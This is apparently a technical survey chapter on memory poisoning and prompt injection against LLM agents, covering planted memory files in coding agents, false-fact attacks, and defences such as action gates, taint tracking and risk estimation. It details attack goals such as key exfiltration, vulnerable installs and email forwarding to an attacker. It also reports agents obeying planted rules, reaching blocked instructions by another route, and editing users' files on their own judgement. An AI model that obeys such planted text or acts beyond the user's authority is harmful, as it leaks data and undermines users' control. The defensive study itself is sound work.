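*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of the text as though the programmer had written it. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

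The NCSC argues that language models have no equivalent remedy, because they don't distinguish internally between instructions and data. Separate channels and special markers can influence what a model does, but nothing inside the model prevents data from acting as an instruction. The NCSC therefore advises developers to limit what a successful injection can do rather than expect a complete fix. The argument applies to current models, but a future architecture might enforce the separation.

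Even a model that never obeyed a command in memory could still be influenced by what it retrieves. *SMSR* describes this as "data IS instructions", because retrieved memories act as examples for the model to imitate. If the assistant retrieves three records of past parcels, each sent with Alder and without a price comparison, it may handle the next parcel the same way, even though no record contains an instruction to do so.

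A false fact stored in memory can mislead an agent even if it doesn't give the agent an example to follow. The attack texts in *SMSR* read like ordinary updates to company policy and contained no obvious injection wording. The model couldn't check an invented company's expense limit against its training, so it repeated what the memory contained. The attack succeeded in all ten scenarios against an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a further test, the agent rather than the researcher wrote the false record, after ordinary queries, and 65.3% of attacks succeeded when there was no defense.

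A more obedient model offers no protection here, because the agent is looking up company policy and applying it, as its developer intended. This is also why Karunanidhi's 360 false statements matter even though they contain no commands. Memory is useful only because it changes what an agent says and does, so a record that couldn't influence the model would be safe, but there would be no reason to retrieve it.

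### Planted memory files in Claude Code and Codex

Gadgil and colleagues measured how much influence a planted record has on two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with project files, financial notes and rules for the assistant's behaviour. They then added one malicious rule to a memory file and gave the agent an ordinary task. The rules pursued three goals:

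- Key theft: a file that loads automatically told the agent to add code to every new program that would read out the user's private access key. The rule presented this as a licence audit.
- Unsafe installation: a file of technical preferences told the agent to install an old version of a software package with known vulnerabilities.
- Brand promotion: a file of general behaviour rules told the agent to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

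The agent read the last two files only if it followed a pointer to them. In one experiment, the agent had a single session. In another, it kept its files across three tasks, of which only the second was unrelated to the attack. "Rule remained" is the share of these three-task sequences in which the malicious rule was still in memory at the end. Each percentage comes from ten trials.

| System and model | Goal | Single session | Repeated: first task | Repeated: last task | Rule remained |
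|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | Key theft | 80 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | Unsafe installation | 100 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | Brand promotion | 10 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | Key theft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | Unsafe installation | 90 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | Brand promotion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
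| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Key theft | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Unsafe installation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Brand promotion | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Key theft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Unsafe installation | 80 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Brand promotion | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always refused to add the code that reads out the key, but both usually installed the vulnerable package, which looked like a normal project requirement. A model's refusal to follow an openly harmful rule is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse a plausible one. With ten trials per cell, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%.

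Some low rates don't reflect resistance. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it accepted the rule as legitimate. In one case it copied the rule into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package. Haiku 4.5's rate dropped from 80% to 10% on the last task because the package was already installed.

Haiku's rate for key theft rose from 60% to 100%. By the last task, an earlier program in the project already contained the malicious code, and Gadgil and colleagues think this made the model less suspicious. That would fit *SMSR*'s argument that stored examples shape behaviour, although chance could explain a difference of this size in ten trials.

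A model may recognise an attack and still leave it in place. Opus 4.7 refused to promote the credit card, described the rule as a likely injection and asked whether the user wanted it deleted. The rule survived in nine of ten sequences, so a later session with a weaker model could follow it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted the rule about the access key and wrote their own security rule in its place. Automatic deletion protects later sessions, but it lets the agent change the user's files on its own judgement.

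When the first and last tasks carried different attacks, the average success rate was 52.5% for Haiku 4.5, 18.3% for Opus 4.7, 22.5% for GPT-5.2 and 41.6% for GPT-5.5. Both malicious rules remained in 81.7% of sequences for Haiku, 93.3% for Opus, 23.3% for GPT-5.2 and 40.0% for GPT-5.5. The order of the attacks mattered for Opus, which installed the package in 70% of trials when that attack came first but never when it came after the rule about the access key. The access key attack may have been obvious enough to make Opus more cautious in the later task.

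Each goal used a different file, so the study doesn't show which type of file is most dangerous. It also tested memory that the workspace presented as guidance to follow, not memory marked as data. It therefore shows how much influence trusted memory has, but not how far a mark like AgentKernel's would reduce it. The workspace also had a rule in favour of brand neutrality, and both Claude models cited the conflict between the two rules when they rejected the planted one. They might have accepted the credit card more often without the neutrality rule.

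Gadgil and colleagues report that outside text seldom led either system to overwrite its own memory files, and they suggest that the systems treat these files as more privileged than others. The result is encouraging, but it rests on early attempts that they didn't count, so there is no rate to compare with other studies.

### More recent tests of resistance

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that attacks often succeeded against Claude Code. The injection success rate was 83.0% for planted text written in the first person, 54.4% for text addressed to the reader and 48.1% for impersonal text. At least some of the experiments ran Claude Code with other companies' models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That may explain part of the contrast with *Bad Memory*, since a model from another developer has had different safety training. An operator can't judge from a product's name alone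 how well an agent will resist.

The paper also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to test whether harmless interactions before the triggering request weaken an attack. On Claude Code, attacks through calendars, emails, shared documents and forms initially succeeded 83.3–96.7% of the time. The success rate stayed above 75% for the first three but fell from 86.7% to 50.0% for forms.

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, and OpenCode, another coding agent, with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For each of 12 classes of software weakness, they wrote one malicious memory file that presented removing security checks as good engineering and another that demanded it. The agents then completed 36 programming tasks with and without these files.

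Santos de Moura and Güler found that some agents flagged a memory file as an attack and still produced vulnerable code. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, so a developer who read them would often have been warned. OpenCode mentioned the file almost exclusively in its reasoning trace, not in its message to the developer. An operator therefore shouldn't count a warning as a successful defence, and the test has to check the code as well as the message.

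### What each technique earns

A technique can make an attack less likely, protect control flow or protect values. The table's entries apply to techniques that the developer has implemented correctly.

| Technique | What it earns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters or a "non-executable" mark | A lower probability that the model obeys a planted command | The model follows the command anyway, imitates an example or believes a false fact |
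| Training to rank instructions by source | A lower probability, probably with a larger effect on open commands than on plausible facts | New attacks work, or memory arrives with the user's rank |
| Typed entries | A lower probability, and a known set of choices if no field accepts free text | An allowed field holds a false value |
| Planning without access to untrusted text | Protected control flow, within the branches of the plan | A planned action uses a false recipient, price or courier |
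| The same split with a policy on the origin of values | Protected control flow and protected values, where the policy covers them | The agent gives the user a biased answer, or an origin label is wrong |

The techniques in the first two rows are still worth using, since they require few resources and may stop many attacks. But combining several of them doesn't guarantee protection, because the attacker may have one text that defeats them all.

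Split designs give firmer protection because it depends on correct software, complete policies and a planner that receives only trusted material, rather than on how persuasive the planted text is. Developers can inspect and test these parts, but they can't inspect every sentence an attacker might write.

### When skipping the scan is defensible

A designer may have good reasons not to scan. A service that stores memories in encrypted form can't read them, and sending every private note to a hosted language model creates a privacy risk of its own. Leaving the text unscanned is defensible if all of the following hold:

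1. No model that can choose a consequential action reads unscanned text. The text stays in storage, stays behind a reference or goes only to a model without tools.
2. Everything derived from the text, including any summary, keeps its unscanned status.
3. The values that matter for security come from trusted records or from the user's confirmation. These include recipients, amounts, web addresses and permissions.
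4. Unscanned records can't displace or replace trusted ones. Searching the two groups separately and restricting replacement by origin would achieve this.
5. Other programs that receive the text also handle it as data. An assistant that forwards an unscanned note to another agent has to forward its label as well, and the recipient has to respect it.
6. The user can tolerate a wrong answer and can see where it came from. No split between planning and reading stops a false record from appearing in a reply.

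These conditions apply to text the system labels as untrusted. If a channel labeled as the user's can carry text the user didn't write, as happens with "Summarize with AI" buttons, the designer has to correct the label, scan the text, or ask the user to confirm what the agent saves.

Most current coding agents fail the first condition. They load memory files directly into the context of a model that can edit code and run commands, because developers want those files to guide the work. For such an agent, an unscanned memory file is closer to an unreviewed program than to inert data. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to these files and stricter validation at the start of every session.

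The manager's assistant could meet the conditions more easily. It could keep text from courier websites behind references and let a model without tools extract a telephone number when she asks for one. The assistant would show her the number and its source, and she would make the call herself. If she later wanted it to book couriers without asking her, the courier's name would have to come from her own records.

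## Limiting the actions a memory can trigger

An action gate is software outside the model that checks each consequential action just before it runs and allows or refuses it. It can enforce the rule that a courier's name must come from the manager's own records. Its designer assumes that the earlier defences have failed and that the agent has stored a malicious record, retrieved it and treated it as true. The gate only has to stop the resulting booking or payment.

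Checking an action is in one respect easier than recognising a planted record, which can be worded in countless ways. A payment has to name an account and an email has to name a recipient, each in a field that software can read. The check has to cover every route to the action. If the agent can also reach the bank through a browser, checking only the payment tool achieves little.

### How TMA-NM decides on a payment

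Suppose Birch Freight sends an invoice for $1,840 and the manager asks her assistant to pay it. Some weeks earlier, the assistant read a web page claiming that Birch had changed banks, and it saved an account number ending in 4471. Birch's real account ends in 2093. The assistant retrieves the note and proposes a payment to the false account. TMA-NM, the system that labels records by origin, handles the proposal as follows:

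1. It reads the security-relevant value v from the tool call. For a payment, v is the account number.
2. It collects U, the retrieved records of untrusted origin that support v. If U is empty, it allows the payment. Here U contains the note.
3. It collects C, the independent trusted sources that confirm v. If there are at least two, it allows the payment. The firm's supplier register and the bank's payee check both give the account ending in 2093, so C is empty.
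4. It looks for a fresh approval from the user for this exact payment. If there is one, it marks the approval as used and allows the payment.
5. Otherwise it refuses.

For an action a, the whole rule is

allow(a) ⇔ U = ∅ or |C| ≥ 2 or approved(a).

The approval is a single-use token that covers the tool, the account, the amount, a random number and the time. If something changes the account number after the manager approves the payment, the token no longer matches and the gate blocks the payment.

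If Birch really had changed banks, and both the register and the bank listed the new account, the payment would go through without a question. The decision needs no model call and takes about 1.3 microseconds.

If the software fails to trace a disguised account number back to the note, U is empty and step 2 allows the payment. A stricter gate would require evidence that the value came from the user or a trusted source, but the user would have to answer more questions.

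The confirmations also cover only the account, so they don't show whether the money is owed. A planted note that gets the assistant to pay a genuine invoice twice would name Birch's real account, which both sources confirm. The rule as written seems to allow the second payment, so a firm would still need an ordinary check for duplicate invoices.

### What each part of the gate contributes

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* removed each part of its defence in turn and repeated its tests on eight models. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, so the labels provide the security. Removing the trusted confirmations let no attacks through but lowered task completion from 96% to 77%, so the confirmations preserve usefulness. Removing the log of decisions affected neither security nor usefulness, because the log only helps an operator investigate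 afterwards.

An operator can require more than two confirmations. The paper varied the required number, k, from one to four and tested legitimate actions that one to four trusted sources could confirm. The gate allowed an action automatically if at least k sources could confirm it, and otherwise asked the user for approval. With k = 3, for example, every action with only two sources needed the user's approval.

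None of the 18 attacks in this test succeeded at any setting, even k = 1, because the attacker controlled no trusted source. A higher k helped only when the attacker controlled at least one. One compromised source couldn't get a false value past a gate with k = 2. Two independent compromised sources often could, but raising k to 3 stopped them.

The independence of the sources matters as much as their number. When the two compromised sources shared one upstream provider, a gate that counted sources let through 67% of attacks, while one that treated the two as a single source let through none. Under the paper's definition, two sources are independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no common source of data. A supplier register that a clerk fills in from Birch's website and a second source that copies the same website would fail the last condition.

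The paper recommends two confirmations for routine actions that the user can reverse, and more for large payments, permission changes and bulk data transfers. The most dangerous actions should always require the user's approval.

Most of these tests gave the agent a single decision, but a longer one ran over several turns, with one tool call in each. The agent could look something up in an untrusted source or a trusted register, then pay or send. The gate had to treat a number fetched from an untrusted source in one turn as still untrusted when the agent used it in a later one. In 128 episodes per setting, the undefended agent fetched the poisoned value and acted on it 61.7% of the time. The gated agent never did, though its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The paper gives no completion rate for legitimate tasks in this test, so the evidence that the gate preserves usefulness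 comes from the simpler tests.

### Six defences against a stored forwarding rule

These results come from the gate's designer, but an evaluation by another researcher also favours defences that act late. *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences at different layers of an agent, plus an undefended baseline, on nine open models. Each setup ran 40 times per model with an attack and 40 times without, for a total of 5,040 runs.

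Each attack run had four sessions. In the first, the agent searched a company document library for compliance rules and saved what it found. One document, styled as an official memorandum, required staff to copy outgoing emails to an outside auditor, who was actually the attacker. The next two sessions were ordinary. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project email. The attack succeeded if a copy reached the attacker.

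The table gives the attack success rate in percent. The last column leaves out QwQ-32B and Qwen-3.5-122B because Leong's later reruns didn't reproduce some of their results.

| Layer | Defence | All nine models | Seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 88.6 | 99.6 |
| User's message | Filter that removes irrelevant passages | 88.9 | 100 |
| User's message | Classifier for injected instructions | 88.9 | 100 |
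| Retrieved documents | The same type of classifier | 88.9 | 100 |
| Retrieved documents | Small language model as judge | 88.9 | 100 |
| System prompt | Four security rules | 77.8 | 100 |
| Tools | Removal of the tool that recalls memories | 11.1 | 0 |

The defences that scanned the user's message never examined the memorandum that carried the attack. The two that scanned retrieved documents did examine it but never flagged it. One was a classifier trained on only 60 examples, and the other was a judge model with only 1.5 billion parameters. In a separate test, three much larger models acting as judges flagged the memorandum in all 50 presentations, with no false alarms in 50 presentations of harmless documents. The failure of document scanning in the table was therefore due to weak detectors and doesn't show that scanning is useless. However, the separate test used only one attack document,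 and Leong didn't connect the judges to an agent.

The security rules in the system prompt prohibited the agent from emailing any address the user hadn't provided in the current session. The lower average for this defence comes entirely from Qwen-3.5-122B, one of the models with unstable results. The other models that were vulnerable without a defence still sent the copy.

Only the last defence, Memory Sandbox, consistently reduced the attack success rate, which fell to zero on eight of the nine models. The agent could still list the names of its stored records, but it had no tool for reading their contents. Memory Sandbox stops the agent from reading its memory and never examines the email, so it isn't strictly an action gate.

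The defense's effect on an agent's usefulness is harder to judge than the results suggest. In runs without an attack, every agent still attempted the user's email task, but that task needed nothing from memory. Leong didn't test tasks that require memory, and stored notes are of little use if an assistant can't read them. Under attack, Qwen-2.5-72B stopped before attempting the email task in all 40 runs.

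### Why the check belongs on the email

Some models found the same instruction elsewhere. With no defence in place, QwQ-32B never sent anything to the attacker, but with Memory Sandbox it did in all 40 runs. Unable to read its memory, it searched the document library, found the original memorandum and followed it. This result didn't recur on QwQ-32B, but other models used the same workaround, and the attack succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on Mistral Large 3, 22 on a hosted version of gpt-oss-120b and 13 on GLM-5.

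GPT-5.1 behaved similarly when Leong removed the recall tool only for the last session. The attack succeeded in 74 of 99 runs, always after a search of the library, and in none of the 285 runs without the library search tool. A fault in the test's memory tool affected what the agent had saved in these runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the logs show which route the text took.

A gate on outgoing email would cover both routes because it checks the recipient wherever the agent found the address. Leong tested the rule that such a gate might enforce, but only as a system prompt instruction. The instruction told the agent to distrust its memory and to email only addresses that the user specified in the current message. GPT-5.1 followed it in all 50 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini ignored it in all 50. Software that compares the recipient with the user's message would apply the rule the same way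 with either model.

A warning placed in front of the recalled text, saying that nobody had validated it, had no effect on either model. Both sent the copy in all 50 runs.

Leong also built a filter that comes closer to enforcement. The agent can still read its memory, but the filter removes forwarding instructions and any email address that isn't in the current message. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero on three models. An attacker could evade the filter by disguising the address in the stored text. A check at the moment of sending would be harder to evade this way, because the address must then be in a form that the mail system accepts.

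The strict version of this rule would annoy the manager because she asks her assistant to "write to Birch" and never types the address. A practical gate would also accept addresses from a contact list that only she can change.

Blocking every email that follows a memory read would be too crude, because legitimate emails often rely on memory too. Leong cites his own related work on 13 models, in which a detector for that sequence wrongly flagged 24.7–57.6% of harmless runs. The gate therefore has to examine the details of the action.

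Tests of a gate, or of a model without one, also have to include a real action. GPT-5.4 saved the forwarding rule in all 40 runs but sent nothing when the user asked for a draft, which could be mistaken for resistance. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol did so in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20, although neither had done so in 40 draft requests. Each of these emails also went to the right person, so a gate that stops checking after the first valid recipient would miss the attacker.

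Leong used one attack document and one type of task, and nearly every combination gave the same result in all 40 runs. The runs show that the results are repeatable under fixed conditions, but they provide much less evidence about other attacks.

### Delayed theft and the cost of blocking it

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that targets sensitive information, whereas the forwarding attack copies whatever the user sends. The attacker sends one email to a person whose assistant can read the inbox. The assistant stores part of the email in memory, where it stays inactive until the user mentions finances, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. The stored text then leads the assistant to email those details to the attacker.

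An automated search rewrote the emails for each type of memory and each defence. It ran the agent, scored the result and kept the more promising versions. The researchers then tested the best version on cases the search hadn't used. With no defence and 100 harmless sessions between the planting and the sensitive conversation, the attack succeeded in 80–100% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory system.

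One of the four defences is a gate on outgoing email. It gives each session a label, which starts as untainted (U), and follows four rules:

1. If the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a record labelled tainted (T), the session becomes tainted.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Every new memory record takes the current label of its session.
4. The software blocks all tools that send email while the session is tainted.

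Piet and colleagues prove that this stops the attack. The agent has to read the inbox before it can store the planted text, so by rules 1 to 3 the record carries the label T. The text can affect a later session only if the agent retrieves it, and rule 1 then taints that session. Rule 4 allows an email only from an untainted session, so the later session can't send one. The proof holds whatever the model does and however the attacker words the email, provided the software identifies every tool that reads outside text and every tool that can send data out.

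The other defences act earlier, on what the agent stores. The table shows results for all four defences on Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable store of past conversations. Task success is the average over seven kinds of ordinary task, without an attack. Both rates are percentages.

| Defence | Attack success | Task success | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 | Nothing |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5 | 89 | Recall of the assistant's earlier suggestions |
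| Store nothing after the agent has read email | 5 | 71 | Memory of sessions that involved the inbox |
| Limit each stored passage to 80 characters | 30 | 89 | Some detail across many tasks |
| Block sending from tainted sessions | 0 | 71 | Sending after reading email |

The gate's 71% average combines five kinds of task that worked almost every time with two that never did. One of the two failures was replying to an email with words the user had dictated. If the manager has her assistant open a message from Birch and says "reply that four o'clock is fine", the gate blocks the reply, even though no malicious text was involved.

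Storing only the user's messages looks like the best compromise in this table, but its effectiveness depends on the type of memory store. Piet and colleagues left this defence out of their tests on an explicit list that the agent maintains through a tool, because they couldn't enforce it reliably there. The length limit's protection also varied, and with Gemini on that same list, attacks succeeded 85% of the time with or without the limit. Each attack rate comes from only 20 test cases, so small differences between defences mean little, and a measured rate of zero alone would be compatible with a true rate of about 16%. The evidence for the gate also includes its proof.

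How much a defence reduces an assistant's usefulness therefore depends on what people use the assistant for. An assistant that only reads and summarises email loses little if the gate stops it from sending, but one that handles correspondence loses a central function. Piet and colleagues found no public data on how people use such assistants, so they publish separate results for each kind of task, which operators can weight by their own use.

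*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* rebuilt the Trojan Hippo attack for its own benchmark. The attack succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, 44% with an LLM judge, and 0% with TMA-NM. Across this and three other rebuilt attacks, agents completed 264 of 384 legitimate tasks both with and without TMA-NM.

TMA-NM blocks fewer legitimate emails than the session rule because it checks the recipient of each email instead of restricting the whole session. The assistant can read a message from Birch and still write to a colleague whose address the manager supplied. But this works only if the software tracks which record supplied each value. The session rule doesn't require such tracking, because it treats everything in a tainted session as possibly influenced by whatever came before it. A firm that can't trace values reliably could apply the session rule and have the manager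 approve each blocked email.

Checking only the recipient also leaves the email's contents unchecked. Planted text could cause the assistant to email a confidential price list to a legitimate customer. The recipient check would allow this email, but the session rule would have blocked it.

### When a trusted tool supplies the false value

TMA-NM requires two confirmations only for values from untrusted records. Values from the user's request or a trusted tool need no confirmation. Suppose an intruder changes Birch's account number in the firm's supplier register. If the assistant takes the number directly from the register, U is empty and step 2 allows the payment without a second source.

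In the paper's test of a single compromised source, by contrast, the source only confirmed a value that an untrusted record had supplied, so the zero in that test doesn't apply to the register. The paper lists a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk. For large payments, an operator could require a second independent source even when the first is trusted. Many firms already do this when a supplier changes its bank details, for example by phoning a number they have on file.

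The user can also create the same gap unknowingly. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* reports that biased answers remained common under every defence it tested, including TMA-NM. If the manager asks for Birch's account number, the assistant may give her the false one. If she then pastes it into her next request, it counts as her own value and passes the gate. Showing the source beside the number gives her a chance to notice the error, but the software can't tell whether she checked.

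Many biased answers never reach a gate that checks the agent's actions. For example, a manager who reads that Alder is the approved carrier may telephone Alder directly. A defence that examines only actions would not prevent the loss of accuracy that Karunanidhi measured with false statements.

### What an approval is worth

These experiments show that the software requests approval at the right moment, but not how carefully people respond, because no real people answered the requests. TMA-NM's guarantee does not cover a user who approves a false payment because the request looks ordinary.

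In the multi-turn test, the undefended agent acted on the poisoned value in 61.7% of episodes. If the gate turned each of those actions into a question and the manager approved one in five without checking, about 12% of the attacks would succeed. If the manager approved half without checking, about 31% would succeed. These approval rates are assumptions, and the real rate probably rises with the number of questions.

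An operator can reduce the number of questions by having trusted sources confirm routine values and by asking only about actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The request should name the source of the value, as it should when re-confirming an old memory, and point out that the account differs from the one she paid last month. For a new account, the software could require her to enter the number from the supplier's contract, which she would have to look up.

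An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask for approval. It can hold the payment until morning, which is safe but may defeat the purpose of running it unattended. A wider approval given in advance, which PPMF's design allows, would avoid the delay but give less protection.

### Which actions need a gate

A developer has to decide which actions are consequential before a gate can check them. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* used five types: payments, bank transfers, purchases, changed settings and sent data. Piet and colleagues' email assistant had so few tools that they were easy to classify. They listed the tools that search or read the inbox as sources of untrusted text, and those that send, reply or forward as ways for data to leave.

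A web browser is harder to handle because it belongs on both lists: opening a page brings in outside text, and the address the agent requests can carry data out. In Unit 42's demonstration, the travel chatbot leaked the user's conversation through its web tool, which a developer might well have classed as read-only. If the session rule put the browser on both lists, the agent could open only one page. A more practical gate might allow only approved sites once the agent has handled private information, or check addresses for data that doesn't belong there.

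Coding agents are harder to limit because one command-line tool can list a file, delete a folder or upload a database, and no single field holds the value to check. A developer can replace the tool with narrower ones, or run it on an isolated machine with no passwords and no network access. Even then, a planted memory can cause harm through an ordinary edit. In tests by Santos de Moura and Güler, memory files led agents to leave security checks out of their programs. The harmful act was writing code, which the user had asked for. The natural place for a gate against such edits is the step that merges or deploys the code, and the gate has to examine the code itself.

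The list also needs maintenance. Suppose a developer connects a calendar tool and nobody classifies it. If the gate treats unlisted tools as harmless, the agent can send text to an outside address in an invitation without triggering the gate, and nothing will show that the tool is missing from the list. A gate that treats unlisted tools as consequential avoids this, but it will interrupt users until somebody reviews the new tool.

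## Estimating and repairing the harm from missed content

Even with a complete list of consequential actions, an action gate will allow some harmful ones, and it does not remove planted records from memory. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all controls are applied. An operator can estimate it by tracing malicious text from its arrival to the damage it causes and judging how often the text gets through each step.

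### The chain and a worked example

For a given period, such as a month,

expected harm = A · w · m · K · r · f · a · H,

where

- A is the number of malicious texts that reach the agent,
- w is the share of them that the agent tries to save,
- m is the share of those that every check misses,
- K is the number of later requests to which a stored record is relevant before somebody removes it,
- r is the share of those requests for which the system retrieves the record,
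- f is the share of retrievals after which the model believes or follows the record and proposes a harmful action,
- a is the share of those actions that the gate allows, and
- H is the average harm from one of them.

For the company whose agents write 100,000 records a month, ten of them malicious, A · w = 10. The full Aegis pipeline had a recall of 0.832 on indirect injections. At that recall, m = 0.168, and about 1.7 of the ten malicious records enter the store. Suppose each of these is relevant to four requests that month, the system retrieves it for 90% of them, and the model follows it in 70% of those cases. Without a gate, the company should expect 10 × 0.168 × 4 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 4.2 harmful actions. If each costs $500, the expected harm is about $2,100 a month. A gate that stops 90% of these actions reduces it to about $210.

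The gate changes only a, so the 1.7 planted records stay in the store and another 1.7 arrive the next month. After a year without repair, the store would hold about 20, and the monthly harm would be 12 times that of the first month, with or without the gate. Among other controls, expiry times and repair lower K, and trust ranking lowers r. Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the expected harm, so an operator can start with whichever is easiest to reduce.

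The formula leaves out false answers that don't lead the agent to act. These answers need a separate estimate without the factor a, because no gate checks them.

The number of attacks, A, is usually the hardest factor to know. Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant memories, so A isn't zero, but a count of attempts in email traffic doesn't give a rate per user. The web survey by Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, agents that read 50,000 random pages a month would encounter such a page about every two months. The survey doesn't measure attacks emailed directly to a company, and few of the instructions it found may have targeted memory. An operator can calculate the harm per attack first and then try several values of A.

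### How misses add up

If the detector catches each malicious record with a probability of 0.832, independently of the others, it catches all ten with a probability of 0.832¹⁰ ≈ 0.16. The chance that at least one gets into the store is therefore

1 − 0.832¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

It is a strong assumption that the detector misses each record independently. If the ten records were identical copies and the detector always gave the same verdict on the same text, it would catch all of them or none. The chance of any getting through would fall to 16.8%, but all ten would get through together. The expected number of stored records is 1.68 in both cases. Correlated misses therefore happen in fewer months but let more records through when they do, which matters to a company that could handle one wrong booking but not ten.

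Combining detectors also helps less when their misses are correlated. Two independent detectors with this recall would both miss only 0.168² = 2.8% of malicious records, but if they miss the same texts, the second adds nothing. Both are likely to miss plain false statements, which contain nothing for either detector to find. They are also likely to miss the fragments that Gao and colleagues studied, which pass every check separately and do harm only when the agent retrieves them together.

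An attacker who adapts can lower the recall. If rewording reduced it from 0.832 to 0.5, five of the ten records would get through on average, and the chance that at least one gets through would rise to 99.9%. The attacker can also make more attempts, so m and A may rise together.

Repeated retrieval has a similar effect once a record is in memory. With the gate from the example, a planted record has a 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 6.3% chance of causing harm on each relevant request. Over 48 requests in a year, the chance that it causes harm at least once is 1 − 0.937⁴⁸ ≈ 96%.

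This calculation assumes that the gate fails at random. A gate is more likely to fail because it doesn't cover some route, such as a browser. Suppose 10% of planted records use an uncovered route and the gate stops all the others. Each record then has only about a 10% chance of ever causing harm, but one that does would cause about 30 harmful actions in the year. The expected number is still about three per record, but the remedy is different, because the operator could remove the whole risk by closing the uncovered route.

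### Measured rates from document to action

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured three steps in the attack: writing the false memory, retrieving it and using it. Their attacker controls only a document that a user gives to an assistant, and wants the assistant to store an invented fact about the user. One language model writes a reusable attack template, and another criticises its failures until the template works on many documents and goals.

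The tests of writing to memory used 700 pairs of documents and goals. In 500 pairs, the attacker wanted to change the assistant's opinions or conversation, and in 200, its actions. Some assistants decided what to save, while others had a separate memory manager, a program that reads the conversation and selects what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues then tested 400 of the goals in new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory.

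The table shows the results for actions, in percent. The last two columns cover related requests only.

| Model | Written by the assistant | Written by a memory manager | Retrieved | Followed, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 59.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 95 | 82 |
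| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 82.5 | 95 | 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored planted memories about actions, but it followed them 60% of the time once they were in its context. An operator who tests only whether the model stores planted memories would overestimate how well it resists those that arrive another way, such as from another agent. Sonnet was also less resistant to memories meant to change its conversation rather than its actions, storing 64.2% of them when it managed its own memory.

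Relevance to the request made a large difference. For unrelated requests, the system retrieved 13–18% of the planted memories about actions, and the models followed 6–17% of those. K should therefore count only related requests, or r and f should be averages over all requests.

Multiplying rates from separate tests can give the wrong total. For GPT-5.4, the separate rates multiply to 79% (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83). But when Pulipaka and colleagues calculated success over the whole chain, it ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% across the models for actions on related requests. The results probably differ because the researchers tested retrieval and use on a common set of goals, whether or not the model would have stored them. The memories a model does store may be less likely to lead to harm. A reliable estimate requires following the same attacks from start to finish.

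The denominator of each rate also matters. The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* gives 60–89% as the share of successful injections that led to the attacker's intended action, while the full paper's results give it as the share of successful retrievals. The difference is small for related requests, because retrieval almost always succeeded, but it would be large for unrelated ones.

The attacker's effort changed the results more than the choice of memory design did. An earlier attack, which hides the planted fact in a made-up user review, got 3.0% of its action goals into GPT-5.4's memory, while the optimised template got 97.0%. The attacker's effort also mattered against instruction-based defences on some models. Automatically optimised security instructions cut successful writes on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2% for conversational goals, but an attacker who adapted the template to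 the defended prompt raised them to 64.6%. With the same instructions, successful writes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero even after adaptation. The value of m or w for one model therefore can't be used for another.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude in 24 and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these figures show that such attacks also work on real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would work.

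### From write to verified consequence in MemSecBench

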